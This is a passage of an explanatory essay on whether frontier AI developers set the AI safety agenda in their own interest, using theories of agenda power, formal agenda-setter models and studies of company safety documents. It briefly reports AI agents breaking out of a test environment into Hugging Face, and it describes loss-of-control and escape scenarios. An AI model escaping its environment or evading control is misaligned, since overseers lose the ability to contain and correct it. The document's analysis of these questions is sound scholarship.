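# How frontier developers shape what counts as AI safety and alignment

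## What agenda power is and how it can be detected

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish much of the most cited research on how to make AI safe, fund some outside research, and write their own rules for handling dangerous models. Legislators have since borrowed some of their terms. Much of the argument about AI policy is therefore about how much a handful of companies can influence which harms other people treat as safety problems.

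Some people hold that frontier developers set the AI safety agenda in their own interest. Others say that a movement outside the companies created the agenda, and that the companies absorbed and changed it. Still others think that nobody's interests explain very much, because the agenda follows expertise and real risk. To choose among these accounts, one needs some idea of what power over an agenda is and what would count as evidence of it. Political scientists debated both questions from the 1950s to the 1980s, mostly by studying American cities, and most of the useful tools come from that debate.

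### What "safety" and "alignment" cover

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, but this definition doesn't specify which harms count. Alignment means making an AI system pursue either what its designers or users intend or what is good, and its meaning has shifted over time. Neither definition settles hard cases about what counts as safety or alignment.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software ranks women below equally qualified men. This harm comes from an AI system, so it is a safety problem under a broad definition of safety. Whether it is also an alignment failure depends on whose intentions count. If the employer wanted the best candidates, the software fails to do what he intended. But if he wanted it to reproduce his past hiring, which favoured men, it does what he asked and is misaligned only if alignment means pursuing what is good.

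Another example is a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot for companionship. The user wants to talk, the company wants the user to come back, and the chatbot does what both want. Any harm builds up in the user's life over months and may not show in any single answer. Loss of control, in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control, is a different kind of case, and many people who work on alignment regard it as the central one.

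*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) contains the nearest thing to an official list of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, as do more ordinary failures such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice (ASIS International, *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary for security professionals). AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists companion apps, which serve tens of millions of people, under risks to human autonomy. IISD's list has no separate heading for biased hiring.

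The absence of bias from the list doesn't show that somebody kept it off. A list of three categories leaves most things unnamed, bias could count as a reliability problem, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. Still, another panel could have chosen different categories. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) defines agenda-setting power as one actor's power to set the agenda another must follow, which limits the other's options to those the first finds acceptable. Its example is the early choice of whether to build a model at all, which people who control the resources too often keep to themselves. The definition is adequate, but it gives no way to tell an imposed agenda from one that everybody agreed on.

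### Three faces of power

The simplest test of power comes from Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Four years later, in *Who Governs?*, he studied power in New Haven in three areas, which David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* lists as urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, Dahl recorded who had proposed an alternative that won, who had vetoed someone else's, and who had proposed one that failed. He then added up the successes and defeats. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential, and found that they were different people in different areas. Political scientists call this the pluralist conclusion.

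An advantage of this method is that when A and B openly want different things and A gets his way, nobody has to guess what would have happened without A. For AI, a researcher could count how many of the bills that a developer opposed became law. That count would be useful, but it would miss proposals that were never introduced as bills.

E. E. Schattschneider had already described what a count of this kind leaves out. He wrote in 1960 that all political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "organization is the mobilization of bias." Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the phrase for the prevailing values, rituals and rules of procedure that regularly benefit some groups at the expense of others. Their article "Two Faces of Power" appeared in 1962, the year after Dahl's book. Stone (2006) says they wanted a third way that was neither elitist nor pluralist. They argued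 that winning an open decision is only one face of power, and that A also has power over B when A strengthens values and practices that confine public debate to issues harmless to A. This second face is agenda power, which means keeping an issue from reaching the point of decision or fixing the terms on which it gets there.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, then named this process nondecision-making. A nondecision is an act, rule or habit that stops people from raising a challenge to existing interests, or from getting a decision on it. If a town council debates a complaint and chooses to do nothing, that is still a decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* takes an example of a nondecision from an existing study of a small town called Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town,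 that it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts. In their 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that this can happen at several points: a demand may be stifled before anyone voices it, kept covert, blocked before it reaches the people who decide, or thwarted when officials carry out the decision.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguished power from authority. If B complies with A's demand for fear of a penalty, A has exercised power in their strict sense. If B complies because the demand is reasonable in light of B's own values, A has authority. Suppose a legislator adopts a developer's list of dangerous capabilities because she finds the reasons for it good. On this account, the developer has authority with her but has not exercised power over her. If the developer only appeared able to justify the list, Bachrach and Baratz would call its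 authority "false". This distinction is hard to apply in AI because the companies know more about their own models than the people who would have to judge the reasons.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, enlarged in 2005), the theorist Steven Lukes argued that even agenda power was too narrow an idea. Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances that the political system shut out, and where they found none they presumed consensus. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power is to keep grievances from forming. People whose wants and beliefs others have shaped may accept their position because it seems natural or because they can imagine no alternative. This third face of power can operate through the media, control of information or ordinary upbringing. It needs neither open conflict nor, in Lukes's view, a conscious plan. But he limited it to cases where those exercising power could have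 known the consequences. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers are unaware of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking might do harm.

The usual account of the three faces of power treats Dahl rather harshly. As Baldwin points out, Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin thinks the disagreement was much more about how to measure power than about the concept itself. If he is right, the debate is more useful for studying AI developers, because the dispute over them lacks measurement.

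### Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length, Matthew Crenson set out to measure the second face of power by trying to explain why many American cities had not made a political issue of their dirty air. He showed that neither the cities' pollution levels nor the social make-up of their populations could fully account for the differences between them. He also compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

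US Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the company, whereas East Chicago had several steel firms. Crenson was struck by how little US Steel did. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution, because people expected the company to react badly. When activists began to press, its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible but take no position. "If only there had been a fight," one activist recalled, "then something might have been accomplished!" The issue eventually came into the open, largely because of the threat of state or federal action, and the town wrote an ordinance. By Crenson's account, US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance too, through its reputation for power and seldom by direct intervention. The company would therefore hardly appear in a tally like Dahl's.

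Because two cities are a small sample, Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry kept silent. People tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern, and Crenson concluded that activists who promote one issue may drive another off the agenda. People who work on present-day harms from AI similarly complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. If Crenson was right, this can happen without anyone intending it.

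The comparison of the two cities does not separate the effect of industry's reputation from that of party strength, because Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. A strong party could have held the issue back by itself, since the benefits of clean air are spread widely and party machines prefer favours they can give to particular people. The interviews let Crenson examine the two factors separately, and they support him, because in cities where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances.

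Baldwin raises a more awkward objection. Lukes treats Gary as a clear case because people would rather not breathe poison, but each time he adds the proviso that clean air need not mean unemployment. Baldwin replies that this assumes away the central issue, since a steelworker who expected clean air to cost jobs might have chosen the smoke. The point is fair, but East Chicago was also a steel town, and it acted on air pollution thirteen years before Gary. Perhaps its workers felt safer because no single employer could take all the jobs away. If so, the cities differed because of one company's hold over jobs in Gary, which is close to what Crenson said.

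### Can anyone observe what did not happen?

Other critics doubted that research of this kind was possible at all. Nelson Polsby wrote in 1963 that for every event there is an infinity of alternatives that did not occur. If the researcher chooses which of them matter, the researcher's own politics will determine the result. Polsby accepted one solution, which was to study the outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. He thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting those anyway, provided people pursued them openly.

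Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, argued that the concept of nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and requires data that are hard or impossible to get. Even the available data, he argued, support no sensible conclusion about who has power. He added that no scholar had yet done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, though Crenson's book did so that same year. If a theory predicts that people in a certain position will demand something and they do not, either power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Frederick Frey defended the idea in a comment, but Wolfinger's *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* lists the unsatisfactory state of Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures first among the points on which the two men agreed.

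Bachrach and Baratz had a partial answer to Polsby's worry as early as 1963. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that an observer can see a latent issue and the rules and values that stand in its way. The observer can therefore record the grievance and the obstacle and study how one affects the other. This answers the worry only where somebody has a grievance.

Lukes argued that power may have been exercised even where this is difficult to show. He added that every claim about power, including Dahl's, implies a counterfactual about what B would have done if not for A. Open conflict provides that counterfactual. Without open conflict, the researcher has to give grounds for expecting that B would have thought or acted differently, and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. Lukes thought Crenson had done both for Gary, but he admitted that other cases would be much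 harder and that the evidence would never be conclusive.

This answers much of Wolfinger's objection. A theory about what people would want if left to themselves is weak evidence on its own, but it is much stronger when similar people, in a place where the supposed power is absent, ask for what the theory predicts.

Keith Dowding later wrote that "luck is not power" and blamed much of the confusion in the earlier debate on a failure to see this. A group can get what it wants because circumstances happen to favour it, even if nothing it did made any difference. *Power and Luck*, an essay on Lukes's website, questions how much the distinction explains. It still seems worth keeping for AI, because a developer may benefit greatly from an agenda that it had no part in making.

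### What the agenda setter can and cannot get

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides a model for calculating how much agenda power is worth to the person who has it. The agenda setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget possible. The official proposes a level of spending, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law prescribes and the official cannot change. Nobody else may make a proposal, so the voters cannot hold out for the amount they would like best. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get through and may increase it. For example, voters will accept a very generous school budget if rejecting it would leave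 them with no school at all.

The same reasoning works for a setter who wants less than the decider does. Imagine a scale of strictness for AI rules that runs from 0, no rule, to 10. A legislator with the deciding vote would like a 6. The setter, who alone can put forward a text, would like a 2. Write *q* for the rule that stays in force if the legislator says no. She accepts a proposal *p* whenever it is at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is:

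|*p* − 6| ≤ |*q* − 6|

If there is no rule at all, *q* = 0. This fallback is 6 points from what the legislator wants, while the setter's favourite, 2, is only 4 points away, so she votes for it. If other people could make proposals, someone would offer 6 and she would accept. Control of the proposal has therefore moved the result by 4 points. Nobody has deceived or threatened her, and she is better off than before the vote. An observer who recorded only the vote would see a setter who favoured regulation and a legislator who agreed.

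Suppose a rule of strictness 5 is in force. This fallback is 1 point from her ideal of 6, so she will accept only rules from 5 to 7. Every other rule in that range is further from the setter's ideal of 2, so the setter cannot weaken the rule and does best to propose nothing. Proposing nothing still has some value to the setter, because it keeps her from getting a rule of 6.

| Rule already in force | What the legislator will accept | Result | Distance from her ideal of 6 |
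|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 4 |

Agenda power depends on how bad the fallback is for the person who decides. The last two rows show that a fallback rule far too strict for her taste gives the setter as much room as one far too lax. In many countries employment law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not software does the ranking, so a legislator who dislikes a weak proposal on biased hiring tools can reject it and still rely on existing law. For a long time, no law covered loss of control of a model. Other things being equal, developers can be expected to have more agenda power on that issue.

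The calculation also shows that a setter who proposes only what will pass can still have power. The setter in the example gains 4 points by choosing, from all the texts that would pass, the one the setter likes best. This corrects Bachrach and Baratz, who warned that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass can hardly be said to have power over Congress just because the bills pass. They were right that a high success rate doesn't establish power, but detecting the setter's power also requires knowing which other texts would have passed.

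The model assumes a monopoly on proposals, which no company has in a legislature. A developer comes closest when legislators have no other source of a workable text or of the technical facts. Control over the facts also matters separately from control over proposals. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) extends the model to a proposer who can also shape what the decider learns before the vote, and who gains from doing so.

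The protection that a good fallback gives is also less secure than the table suggests. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, let the setter make several proposals in turn, each against whatever won the last vote, up to a known final round. They work through a case with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the setter likes in that order. Three voters rank them as follows, best first:

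- voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

The policy in force is *z*, the setter's least favourite, and there are three rounds. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each passes. The three voters can see in the first round that accepting *y* eventually leads to *w*, while rejecting it leads to *x*, and two of them prefer *w* to *x*. Yet all three prefer *z*, the original policy, to *w*, the final one.

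Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Problems with three or more dimensions almost always meet this condition, and problems with one or two typically do not. Legislators are therefore better able to resist the setter when the only question is how strict a bill should be. A real AI bill also has to settle which companies and harms it covers and what companies must report, and a setter who can bundle these questions has more control over the outcome. The result depends on majorities that shift from vote to vote, because a single legislator with a veto could refuse every proposal and keep the existing policy.

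### Four tests

The absence of a harm from the safety agenda is not enough to show that a developer kept it off. The list of four tests here is this reference's own, but each test answers an objection from the debate above.

1. The developer has an interest in the exclusion. It would lose money, freedom of action or reputation if the issue came up, or came up on other terms.
2. There is an identifiable act or rule that keeps the issue out, such as a refusal of access, a condition on a grant or a definition in a policy.
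3. Someone wanted the issue raised. That person or group need not have spoken in public, but the wish has to be theirs and not the researcher's.
4. A comparison indicates that the agenda would otherwise differ. In another place, period or institution, where the developer has less influence and conditions are otherwise similar, the issue gets further.

An interest is the easiest of these to find and the least informative, because Dowding's lucky bystander has one just as a manipulator does. The act or rule distinguishes the two, and it is also the mechanism Lukes required. The third test is a concession to Polsby. The fourth comes from Crenson and will usually be the hardest to meet, because a few similar companies work in the same markets and there may be no contrasting case like his East Chicago.

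Gary does well on three of the four tests. US Steel would have borne the cost of clean air, activists wanted controls, and East Chicago had them thirteen years sooner. It is doubtful whether Gary passes the fourth, which requires an act or rule. The executives' evasions are some evidence of an act, but in the years before any activist spoke up there was only the company's reputation, which is neither. So the tests are somewhat too strict, because they will miss cases in which everyone simply anticipates what a powerful company would want.

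These methods are worse at detecting the third face of power, because people won't ask for an issue to be raised if someone else has shaped what they want. Lukes suggested watching how people behave when the power over them weakens, and gave the Czechs in 1968 as an example. With AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be researchers who leave a company, or groups that lose its funding, and then start to work on different harms.

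## The view that developers set the agenda in their own interest

Many critics of the AI industry believe that frontier developers decide what counts as safety, and that they decide it to suit themselves. The best known is probably the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. Many academics who work on discrimination and accountability agree, as do some investors and engineers who agree with AI Now about little else. Their arguments share three premises:

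1. Developers gain more from some definitions of safety than from others.
2. Developers have the means to spread the definitions that suit them.
3. The definition that prevails in policy and research is one that suits them.

The critics conclude that developers made this definition prevail. That doesn't strictly follow, because the definition could have prevailed by luck even if developers had both a motive and the means to promote it. But if the premises are true, the conclusion is likely enough to be worth checking, and each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

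### Motive, means and match

Showing that developers have a motive requires comparing what different definitions of safety would cost them. Suppose safety means that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer can test for this itself, train the model to refuse, and publish the results. If safety also means compensating people the model harms, courts decide what the developer owes, and the developer loses control of the cost.

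Developers may also gain investment. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, keeps investment going to the few companies able to pursue it. According to the report, warnings of extinction have the same effect because they make flawed systems look all-powerful. AI Now infers this mostly from what executives say in public. Internal documents, or a study of how investors react to such warnings, would be better evidence.

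The evidence that developers can shape the agenda includes their access to government and their influence over research and testing standards. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, in the Oxford Political Review, describes the "narrative power" companies have when governments treat their executives as impartial experts. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to "tell us what rules to implement." When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on AI regulation that September, 13 of the 22 reported guests were chief executives of technology companies. Myers West adds in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a few large firms have influenced AI research for over a decade, through career incentives and what leading conferences reward. According to the AI Now Institute, companies such as Anthropic and Scale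 AI also set, or helped to set, many testing standards at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The standards are better evidence than the guest list, because attending a meeting shows only that someone had a chance to persuade.

To test whether the prevailing definition of AI safety matches developers' interests, we need a description of that definition by someone who wasn't looking for those interests in it. A natural source is the company safety frameworks, where developers state which dangerous capabilities they track and what they will do when a model reaches them. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, finds that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though those of the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere do cover it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects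 to the arrangement itself, in which the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. It argues that the party whose conduct is in question therefore decides which risks society should tolerate.

By contrast, *Brainrot* (2026) maps the harms that companies have prioritised in developing generative AI and finds that discrimination and hate speech were among the main ones throughout. Both findings can be true, because a company can train its chatbot not to produce slurs and still leave discrimination out of the rules that could delay a release. So the view fits fairly well with the rules that bind a developer to act, but poorly with the list of topics the developer says it cares about.

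### Catastrophe in place of present harms

Critics who accept the three premises disagree about what harm results. One group makes the displacement argument that talk of future catastrophe and the technical fixes that go with it draw attention away from the harms people suffer now and the question of who is responsible for them.

The most careful statement of this view is "AI safety on whose terms?", a July 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises it as a case against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which considers the risks of an AI system in the context of the social systems around it. In a passage quoted in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti,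 2024), Lazar and Nelson give their reason. They write that many years of research show that people, if nobody checks them, use advanced digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. They conclude that making AI safe has to include protecting those values.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Engineers can make its predictions more accurate, but this doesn't determine whether a rejected customer can appeal, or whether the bank should use a model for this at all. The answers depend on the bank, its regulators and what the customer can do about a rejection. If safety covers only the engineers' part, no safety programme will cover the other questions.

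Lazar and Nelson didn't dismiss the dangers of more advanced systems. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites their view that only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's "current and potential dangers." In November 2023 Lazar also helped run a workshop that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability.

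Others go much further. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis primarily an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. The AI Now Institute says that such warnings have narrowed the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. Its *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that technologists have replaced the established safety standards of nuclear and military engineering with vaguer tests of "capabilities" and "alignment." Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety more broadly in November 2023, saying it must cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that her speech still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI."

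How people define a safety problem affects where they look for its causes. In 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone who calls this a loss of control will look at the agents and at research on aligning them. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said instead that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well short of Hugging Face's data. Both descriptions may be correct, but hers focuses on what OpenAI failed to do, which leads directly to the question of the company's liability.

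### Rules that keep rivals out

The other group of critics fears too much regulation. Their entry-barrier argument is that large developers talk about danger because they expect strict rules to follow, and those rules would burden large developers less than smaller rivals and open models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, made this argument in an interview in October 2023. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source." He said that they were therefore creating fear of extinction, and that lobbyists were using it to argue for laws very damaging to open-source developers. Rules that require audits or licences would favour large companies, because an audit or a licence costs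 a small company a much larger share of its income than it costs Google. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can neither monitor it nor take it back, so a rule that makes the developer answer for later misuse may end open release altogether.

That autumn, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to make policy serve it over the public. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge in a June essay, comparing the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which sincere reformers supported and bootleggers profited from. Both critics had interests of their own, since Meta released open models and Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups.

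Ng and LeCun both opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and LeCun repeated the accusation of regulatory capture against Anthropic in November 2025. More surprisingly, in August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of a new political fund that opposed strict state rules on AI. Brockman's spending counts against the view that large developers wanted such rules as a barrier to competition.

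### What three companies write about safety

The evidence so far has mostly been what critics say about developers. In *What is Safety?*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied what developers themselves write. They used market-share data to choose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have popular chatbots. They left out Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed business customers, and Perplexity because they regarded its product as a search engine.

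They then searched each company's website through Google for any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They assembled 75 documents from the top 25 results for each company, excluding duplicates, irrelevant marketing and anything by outside authors. The set includes 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 9 help or research documents, and 28 pieces of opinion or interpretation. Collection ended in July 2025.

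They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording gives some people authority and makes some arrangements look natural. One author drafted a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", from a random subset of the documents and revised it with a second author. The two separately coded five more documents per company, refined the list and repeated the exercise. The first author then coded the whole set. Further codes covered style, including metaphors. In the last stage, the researchers compared patterns across documents and looked for omissions.

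The clearest finding is that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility but left accountability vague. They spread responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society. Google, for example, wanted users to avoid trusting a system more than it deserves. De and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify harms that have occurred, and the companies seldom made clear who would face consequences for such harms. OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," but a fiduciary duty is normally one that a beneficiary can enforce in court, and humanity has no obvious way to do that.

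On governance, the companies put their own committees and policies first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman, advised on critical safety decisions. All three companies invited outsiders to collaborate but wanted to limit what outsiders could impose. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible," and Google recommended changing liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Google also wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic." De and colleagues interpret this concession as a way of strengthening Google's authority over everything else. Perhaps it is, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as evidence of authority, it is hard to imagine a document that would count against the thesis.

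These documents list many risks, including bias, toxic language, misinformation, biological weapons and deceptive models. The companies proposed to handle them through a continuous cycle of testing, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), monitoring and feedback. They also warned that no amount of testing would be enough. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," OpenAI wrote. De and colleagues observe that this warning leaves room for failure, though the warning is also plainly true. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. The comparison is a little awkward because regulators in those industries can forbid a reactor or an aircraft to operate.

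These findings support a modified displacement argument, in which the companies have agenda power over the terms of an issue. They named present harms, but described safety as a process that they run and others contribute to, and said little about what happens to the company when the process fails.

The study has limits, most of which De and colleagues acknowledge. They read only public documents, and they regard their interpretations as situated rather than general. They describe patterns as frequent without counting them, and their sample depends on how a search engine owned by one of the three companies ranks results.

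*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted mentions of ethics and safety, though only for OpenAI. Of 424 articles on the company's website from December 2015 to July 2025, 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer and used the word only in his former job title at Uber. The share was higher in research publications, at 31 of 180, and two of the three publications with the most mentions had outside co-authors.

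Counts of this kind can mislead, because an article about unfair hiring may not contain the word "ethics". According to the same study, "policy" was very common on OpenAI's website in 2017 mostly because in reinforcement learning it means a rule by which a program chooses its actions. The difference between web articles and research papers is more informative. It suggests that OpenAI's choice of words depends partly on its audience and partners, although academic papers would probably mention ethics more often regardless of who wrote them.

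### Does the argument hold?

A text can show how a company frames safety, but not whether anyone adopts the framing, since readers may ignore or distrust it. De and colleagues themselves suggest surveys and controlled experiments to find out. Critics can best reply by pointing to the testing standards that companies helped government institutes write. But the officials may have accepted the companies' proposals on their merits, which Bachrach and Baratz would call authority rather than power.

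The view is also weak on motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers both arguments, along with the charge that warnings are advertising, and calls them all clearly false. He replies that experts without ties to large companies are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be very stupid. His evidence is strong against the idea that executives invented the danger to profit from it, but weaker against critics such as the AI Now Institute, who mostly write about what the warnings do and whom they benefit. A sincere warning can still help the person who gives it, and Lukes held that power can operate without a conscious plan. But if the critics give up the claim about intent, they have to show that the warnings have the effects they describe, which takes more than a list of who benefits.

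It also matters which of the two arguments one is testing, because they predict nearly opposite things.

| | Displacement argument | Entry-barrier argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that developers want | Few binding ones, on terms they write | Strict ones that rivals cannot afford |
| Who loses | People whom AI already harms | Small companies and users of open models |
| What the agenda omits | Discrimination, working conditions, liability | Benefits of open models, costs of compliance |
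| Evidence against it | Developers support liability for present harms | Developers fight strict rules on catastrophe |

In the agenda-setter model, developers can get rules that are either stricter or weaker than legislators want. If there is no existing rule, a legislator who wants a 6 on a scale of strictness would accept a developer's proposal of either 9 or 2. Developers' control of the agenda therefore isn't enough to predict which kind of rule they will propose.

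The industry's response to SB 1047, the California bill that Ng and LeCun opposed, is hard to reconcile with the entry-barrier argument. The bill would have required basic documentation and review from the largest AI companies, for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute reports that large parts of the industry fought it, that Anthropic first opposed it and then gave hedged support, and that the governor vetoed it. If the bill would have crippled open models, as its opponents feared, large developers with closed models should have welcomed it. One could answer that the bill placed its burdens on large companies and so was no barrier to small ones, but then it was a poor example of the danger Ng had described.

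AI Now takes the episode as proof that the industry's enthusiasm for safety ended when the rules became binding, which seems fair. But the bill that alarmed the companies grew out of concern about catastrophe, so they can't always rely on talk of catastrophe to keep regulation away.

The displacement argument also assumes that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, made the reverse complaint to Albergotti, saying that people in the field of AI bias were probably broadening the definition of safety to kill efforts against extinction. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always had a broad definition and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that the various camps want considerably overlapping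 outcomes, which suggests that they need not compete for everything. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* grants that a focus on extinction has some value and objects only when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

Events in September 2026 give some reason to doubt that warnings about extinction automatically crowd out other concerns. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction, and the subject dominated the news. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said that the warnings had let companies pose as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. But she also said that the same wave of news had opened a "really important policy opportunity", and the institute's staff spoke repeatedly to the press that month about negligence and liability.

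Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reports that within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development should slow down. Experts cited in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols. AI Now's Boyan Milanov likewise described the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to write its own standards. Because the critics count both opposing rules and requesting them as self-interest, their argument risks being impossible to refute. They could avoid this by saying in advance what would change their minds, such as a developer's support for a binding law that lets outsiders choose which risks it covers and burdens the developer more than its rivals.

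The agreement that followed was much weaker. President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax," signed it at the end of September. It lists voluntary steps and, by Izaguirre's account, largely lets the companies police themselves. The displacement argument predicts this result. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Trump had resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic, so he may well have wanted a weak agreement whatever the companies asked for. Telling the two explanations apart would require the drafts and a record of who proposed and who struck out each term.

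## The view that a movement made the agenda and the companies changed it

People worried about losing control of machines long before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines might come to dominate their makers as they grew more capable. By 2015, a loose movement of philosophers, programmers and donors had turned this worry into a small field of research. The second view of who sets the agenda is that the companies took over the movement's priorities and then changed them. The history of the word "alignment" is a good way to check this, because it is fairly clear who wrote the main texts and who employed the writers.

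### How the meaning of "alignment" changed

The field's founders did not work for AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to these two. Both wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that the outcome could be so good or so bad that the research had to be done before anyone built such a system. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence people build with current methods will escape control and kill everyone. For both, the problem was to give a superintelligence goals that would stay safe however powerful it became, and this had little to do with existing software. Yudkowsky at first called the problem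 "friendly AI" and Bostrom called it "the control problem", but "alignment" later became the usual name.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) brought existing software in. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google, and his co-authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They listed five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

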